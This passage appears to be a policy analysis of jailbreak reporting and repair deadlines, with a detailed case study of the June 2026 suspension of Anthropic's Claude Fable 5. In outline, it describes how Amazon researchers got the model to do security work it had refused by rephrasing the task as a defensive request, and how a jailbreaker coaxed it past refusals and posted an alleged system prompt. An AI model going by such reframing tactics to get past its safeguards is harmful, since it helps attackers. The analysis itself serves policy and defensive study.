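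|---|---|---|
| Anthropic watches its main report channels at all hours | Yes, 24 hours a day, but no time for a reply | Partly researchers, who can see when a person answers |
| Anthropic immediately begins preliminary mitigation of the most severe jailbreaks | No | Mainly Anthropic, since outsiders don't know when it confirmed the severity |
| Anthropic quickly notifies government of significant jailbreaks | No | The officials who receive the notice |
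| Anthropic shares new safeguards for testing | No | Government testers |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind put strong enough safeguards in place for dangerous capabilities | No time limit for repairs | Outside testers, to the extent that the company gives them access |

A researcher could learn a little more by rerunning the reported prompt every hour and noting when it stops working. But this would show only when that wording was blocked, and the researcher might lose their account for the repeated attempts.

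California and New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to leave numerical deadlines out. A company that promised to fix severe jailbreaks within seven days would risk a fine of up to $1 million if it took eight. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to act "promptly". Both laws require the framework to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and New York requires a detailed account, but neither requires a time limit for repairs.

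The public won't see much of what companies report to the states, because both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A bill introduced in May 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), concerns third-party verification that developers comply with the state's transparency and safety rules. An outside verifier could compare a company's claims with its internal records, which a researcher rerunning a prompt can't do.

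### Should the law set repair times?

A jailbreak often harms people who are not the developer's customers. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware may never have bought anything from the company whose model wrote the ransomware, so it can't punish a slow fix by taking its business elsewhere. A legal deadline would give the developer a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly. Such a deadline is also more practical for a hosted model than for software that each user has to patch.

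The main objection is that hurried repairs are often bad. PaperCut, which makes print management software, announced two serious flaws on August 27, 2026, and released an emergency patch the next day. Later that day it had to release a stronger version after working with two outside security firms, Huntress and watchTowr. *Policy Pulse* takes this as a warning against closing a case when a patch is released, before anyone has verified it.

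But PaperCut's users had the stronger patch within about a day of the announcement. The case is better evidence for having outsiders test a quick fix than for waiting. A quick fix does the most harm when the developer stops working after it. Suppose people try a jailbreak 40 times a day and succeed 10 percent of the time. A hurried block would cut the success rate to 4 percent after one day, while a careful repair would stop the jailbreak completely but take 15 days.

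| What the developer does | Successful misuses in 60 days |
|---|---|
| Waits for the careful repair | 40 × 0.1 × 15 = 60 |
| Blocks the jailbreak after one day, then finishes the careful repair | 40 × 0.1 × 1 + 40 × 0.04 × 14 = about 26 |
| Blocks the jailbreak after one day and does nothing more | 40 × 0.1 × 1 + 40 × 0.04 × 59 = about 98 |

If a hurried block counted as a repair under the deadline, the developer could stop there, which could make things worse. A separate, later deadline for a verified repair would avoid this, provided the developer couldn't meet it by blocking too much.

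A single deadline for every jailbreak would also waste effort. CISA tried something similar with software flaws, and Jay Gazlay, who runs its vulnerability management, said of its earlier directives that "we were telling them to do things that were really inefficient". The agency now sets deadlines according to risk, with three days for the worst cases and 14 days for the PaperCut flaws.

Some flaws also outlast any reasonable deadline because nobody has time to fix them. By late August, Anthropic had reported 2,300 flaws that its models found in open-source projects, and only 421, or 18 percent, were known to be fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and many such projects depend on volunteers. OpenAI and Google don't depend on volunteers, but they may still have no quick repair for a jailbreak that exploits one of the model's basic abilities. In those cases, the law would have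 to accept restricted access in place of a repair.

Deadlines could also discourage reporting. If the time limit runs from when a developer learns of a jailbreak, the developer has a reason to avoid learning of it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI already exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and a repair deadline could lead others to do the same.

To make companies less afraid of reporting, the EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to European data-protection law, where reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The principle would do little to reassure a company that expects victims to sue.

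Lawmakers would do better to make it harder for developers to plead ignorance. New York's deadline starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and a repair deadline could start when a credible report arrives. SB 53 already requires developers of the largest models to publish a way for people to contact them. Lawmakers could also require a channel that accepts jailbreak reports, so that a company couldn't avoid the deadline by closing its programme.

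The case for some deadline is strong when a jailbreak gives real help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, but regulators first need data on repair times. They could begin by requiring large developers to report every confirmed universal jailbreak in these fields confidentially within 72 hours, even if no one has been hurt. Developers would also have to send the dates of the first block and the verified repair later. After a year, regulators would know how long good repairs take and could set a limit that a competent developer can meet. In the meantime, they could require a developer to restrict access to the dangerous capability if it can't block the jailbreak within a few days.

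## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both from everyone. The government acted under export law, which sets no deadline for a repair. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

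| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| By June 11 | Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| June 26 | The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
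| June 30 | The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

### From a phone call to an export order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about its researchers' finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

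It is unclear whether Amazon was testing Fable 5 on its own initiative. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

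Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models. The order did not require Anthropic to withdraw them from Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. With such checks it could have kept its American users, though everyone abroad would still have lost access.

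Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. Also, users who send prompts to Fable 5 never receive its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order.

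According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from the letter what it had to fix, or how well the fix had to work before the government would lift the controls.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who had criticised secrecy in AI bounties. Anthropic showed her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

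By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they got it to do much the same work with an ordinary defensive request. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts for testing whether the flaws had been fixed.

On June 30, Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities, and added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this code in its June 12 statement, which described the flaws as minor and already known. Moussouris may be describing the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the flaw.

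Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Haiku could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, which is good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from the answers in it. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because known and planted flaws may be fairly easy to find. To settle that question, someone would need to try the technique on difficult flaws that only Fable 5's underlying model can find. If Fable 5 found those too, the jailbreak would still be serious. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

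The finding is also hard to classify using the list of permitted and forbidden uses that Anthropic published in July. Under that list, identifying flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, and fixing known flaws is benign. But developing exploits is a high-risk use that the safeguards should block, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic's description of the whole finding as borderline therefore fits the flaws better than it fits the exploit code.

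### Why the two sides disagreed

David Sacks, an administration adviser, said that the jailbreak came from "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. In a post quoted by IBTimes UK, he said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. CNAS also writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

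Amazon's credibility was a good reason to investigate quickly. Nobody disputed that the technique worked, but people disagreed about how much it helped an attacker, and that can't be judged from the reputation of those who found it.

Anthropic could not have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or remove the model in that time was in practice a demand to remove it. The company might have been able to send all requests involving code security to a weaker model for a few days, which would have annoyed many programmers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else. It is unclear whether either side suggested this.

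Anthropic objected that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A jailbreak of a stronger model can be more dangerous, but only if it unlocks capabilities that weaker models lack. Neither side has published evidence that this jailbreak did.

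Officials may also have had reasons largely unrelated to the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) also mentions concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

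These concerns would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and went only to selected partners. A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict such a model. If officials mainly worried about who was using Mythos, repairing Fable 5's classifier would not have satisfied them.

The government had also not acted on a more troubling result. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its launch documents that the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

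### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. His claim was separate from Amazon's finding, and officials did not cite it as the reason for the order.

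In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replies that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It says that Pliny coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but did not defeat the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "jailbreak". A model's refusals are one of its safeguards, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the result is harmless. Anthropic reserves the word for methods that also defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Pliny's result looks minor on the published evidence, but screenshots are hard to check, and Anthropic itself decided which were genuine.

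Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is mildly reassuring, although the review may have missed the same kinds of content that the classifiers miss.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that when it fails, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or whether they included new prompts written to beat the classifier, so the figure may cover only prompts much like those in the report.

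Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right that the fix would make the model worse for defenders, because the new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive restrictions before the change.

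Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the classifier flags.

The classifier's benefit is harder to identify. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help there. The classifier makes the public safer only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic denies that it could, and if Anthropic is right, the classifier did more to end the dispute than to stop attackers.

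Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic published this summary of their views on the day the controls ended and included no test results. If accurate, it would strongly support Anthropic, because the old safeguards were in place when the government issued its order. However, strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, so CAISI's view of the whole system doesn't show how severe Amazon's finding was.

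### Who received the report and who judged it

Amazon first told Anthropic privately, which is normal practice. The report then reached the government through a conversation between a chief executive and the Treasury secretary. Anthropic didn't yet have its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, and the government had no standing process for receiving jailbreak reports. Few other researchers could have reached a cabinet secretary in an afternoon, so if a graduate student had found the same jailbreak, the report might never have gone beyond Anthropic.

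No neutral expert publicly rated the severity before the order. Anthropic was judging its own product, and Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Moussouris has relevant experience and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce secretary to lift the controls. She said her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures are better evidence that defenders valued the models than that the finding was minor.

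The government's own assessment is no easier to examine. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

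If CAISI assessed the finding before June 12, even a short published summary would help explain the order. If it didn't, the department acted without a technical judgement from the office it says is responsible for making one.

A shared severity scale would have made the dispute between the two sides more specific. But officials might reasonably hesitate to accept the scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, because Anthropic's own case would probably count as trivial under it.

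Anthropic learned of the technique from Amazon, and none of its public statements indicates that its own monitoring had detected the researchers' tests. This doesn't prove that the monitoring was poor, because the requests resembled those that programmers routinely send. That resemblance would also make it hard to find out whether anyone else had used the technique. Anthropic was keeping conversations for 30 days, so it still had all of them since the launch, but a search would also return a huge number from people fixing their own code. Anthropic's June 30 account doesn't mention such a search.

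### How long did the repair take?

The model was offline for between 18 and 19 days. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic took that long to fix the jailbreak.

| Interval | What the public dates show |
|---|---|
| Release to withdrawal | A little over three days |
| First use of the technique to Anthropic's learning of it | Unknown, but under four days, because the model was new |
| Anthropic's learning of it to the model's withdrawal | Unknown, but under four days |
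| Written order to withdrawal | Under five hours |
| Withdrawal to a working classifier | Unknown, but no more than about 18 days |
| Withdrawal to the return of Fable 5 | Between 18 and 19 days |

Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready or when CAISI finished testing it. If engineers had it working on June 19, the repair took a week and the remaining time was spent on testing and negotiation. If they finished on June 29, the repair took 17 days. Both dates fit what the two sides have published.

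Negotiation took up some of the time. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by the following Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging future jailbreaks. The government then restored Mythos 5 to some users before it restored Fable 5, which suggests that the delay was not only a wait for Fable 5's classifier.

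The letter that restored Mythos 5 also dealt with more than a repair. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place against the model reaching the wrong people. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

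Whichever date is right, the exposure window lasted a little over three days at most, provided that the new classifier worked when the model came back. Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 before June 9 or while the model was offline.

Withdrawing Fable 5 was a very fast response, but it cut off everyone who could use the model, hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's count, including those using it to secure their own systems. Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic had less than four days after Amazon's report, and there is no public evidence that any attacker was using the jailbreak.

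### What happened afterwards

Fable 5 returned with the stricter classifier, while Mythos 5 was at first still limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised to handle severe jailbreaks faster and work more closely with the government. After the relaunch, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way and waste computing power. Anthropic's August change to the biology safeguards did not help programmers, because it involved a different classifier.

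In late November, the page announcing Anthropic's HackerOne programme still contained no results. It did not show how many reports were valid, or whether outsiders had tried to break the classifier that replaced the one Amazon bypassed.

The government kept the power it had used. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the process in the president's executive order of June 2. That order directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Members of both parties asked why the bureau relied on private letters and enforcement when it could write general rules.

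Early access could make a similar incident less disruptive. If Amazon had reported the same finding two weeks before the launch, Anthropic could have retrained the classifier before anyone depended on the model, and a disagreement about severity would have delayed the release instead of shutting down the service. But early testing can't find everything. The people who tested Fable 5's safeguards before June 9 either missed this technique or didn't think it mattered.
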